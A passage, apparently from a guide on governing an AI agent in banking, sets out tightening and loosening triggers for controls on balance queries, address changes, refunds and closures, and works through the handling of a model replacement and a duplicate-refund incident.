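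Under the payment rules, a provider loses its exemption after two bad quarters and can regain it after one good one, so the timing favours the provider. But the burden of proof is on the provider, which has to supply evidence before it resumes using the exemption. Article 20 does not mention waiting for the supervisor's approval.

For actions that are hard to undo, it seems right to let a program tighten controls but require a person to relax them, provided that each automatic tightening is narrow and someone must decide whether it should continue. For example, a program could hold one type of refund overnight, and a named manager would have to decide by the end of the next working day whether to keep, change or end the hold. If she doesn't decide, the hold stays and her superior is told. For questions about account balances, where most errors are easy to correct, a program can both tighten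 and relax the controls.

### The bank's complete set of controls

The table shows how the bank might control the agent's four kinds of action. The numbers are illustrative, and the last two rows give the triggers for changing the controls.

| | Balance questions | Address changes | Refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | A program marks 3,000 answers | People mark 1,000 requests, some from testers posing as impostors | People mark 3,000 requests and test each new instruction | People mark 3,000 requests, then staff make the decisions for a month and compare |
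| **At the action** | The gate releases only the logged-in customer's balance | The customer enters a code sent to her existing phone, and a notice goes to the old address | An automatic reviewer checks every refund, and a person checks those above $500 or in an instruction's first week | A person reads the conversation, and the account keeps working for seven days |
| **During operation** | Weekly count of questions that customers ask twice | Daily count of changes that customers reverse | Daily count by business, and a recheck after seven days | Alert on the day a customer objects |
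| **At review** | Yearly | Every six months | Monthly for errors, quarterly for the limit | Quarterly report to the board |
| **Stricter when** | One customer sees another's balance: answers stop | Impostors succeed twice in a week: staff phone every customer | The recheck chart raises an alarm, or one business has ten refunds in a day: those refunds wait | Two wrong closures in a quarter: staff take closures back |
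| **Looser when** | Engineers fix the fault and 3,000 new tests pass: answers resume automatically | Six months pass without a successful impostor, and validators agree | Rechecks of the next band of amounts find few errors, and the refunds manager agrees | Rechecks of 900 proposals find no mistake, and the board agrees |

If the supplier replaces the model, the approval of all four actions lapses, but the track records of the controls outside the model remain valid. The gate still releases only one customer's balance, and the code still goes to the customer's existing phone. Balance questions can resume the same day if the new version passes its 3,000 tests. For the first week, a person reads all 90 refunds a day, as she would under a new instruction, which takes her four and a half hours daily.

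For closures, the bank can reuse last quarter's evidence by running the new version on the same 900 requests and having staff check only those where the two versions disagree. Suppose the old version made five wrong proposals, of which reviewers stopped three. The new version disagrees with it on 12 requests, correcting all five mistakes but making seven new ones. The difference between five and seven could easily be chance, but seven a quarter is 28 a year. If reviewers catch about half, 14 customers a year would wrongly lose their accounts, which is above the board's limit of 12. Staff therefore take over the decisions, and the agent only proposes, until the engineers have dealt with the new mistakes.

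Replaying old requests can't fully test the new version, because the customers were answering the old version's questions. The new version might have asked something else and received a different answer, so the bank still needs a trial with live requests.

Next, suppose that one Tuesday an online shop's system lists each payment twice but takes the money only once. By noon, 60 customers have reported duplicates averaging $90. The agent wrongly pays the first ten, losing $900. The gate then holds the other 50 because they exceed the limit on refunds for one business, while refunds for other businesses continue. The refunds manager phones the shop, finds that three of the 50 customers did pay twice, and refuses the other 47 refunds.

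A nervous manager might instead have lowered the approval limit for all refunds from $500 to $100. If that sent another 40 requests a day to the reviewer, she would be busy for seven hours instead of five. The queueing formula gives an average customer wait of 21 minutes in that case. Most of the shop's refunds would still have gone through without review, because most were for less than $100.

The manager ends the hold once the shop has corrected its records. Balance questions, address changes and closures continue as before, because the fault gives no reason to doubt them. The testers add the shop's double listing to their test cases. The engineers change the gate to count payments the shop has collected instead of lines on the account, a change that would also have stopped the hotel refunds.
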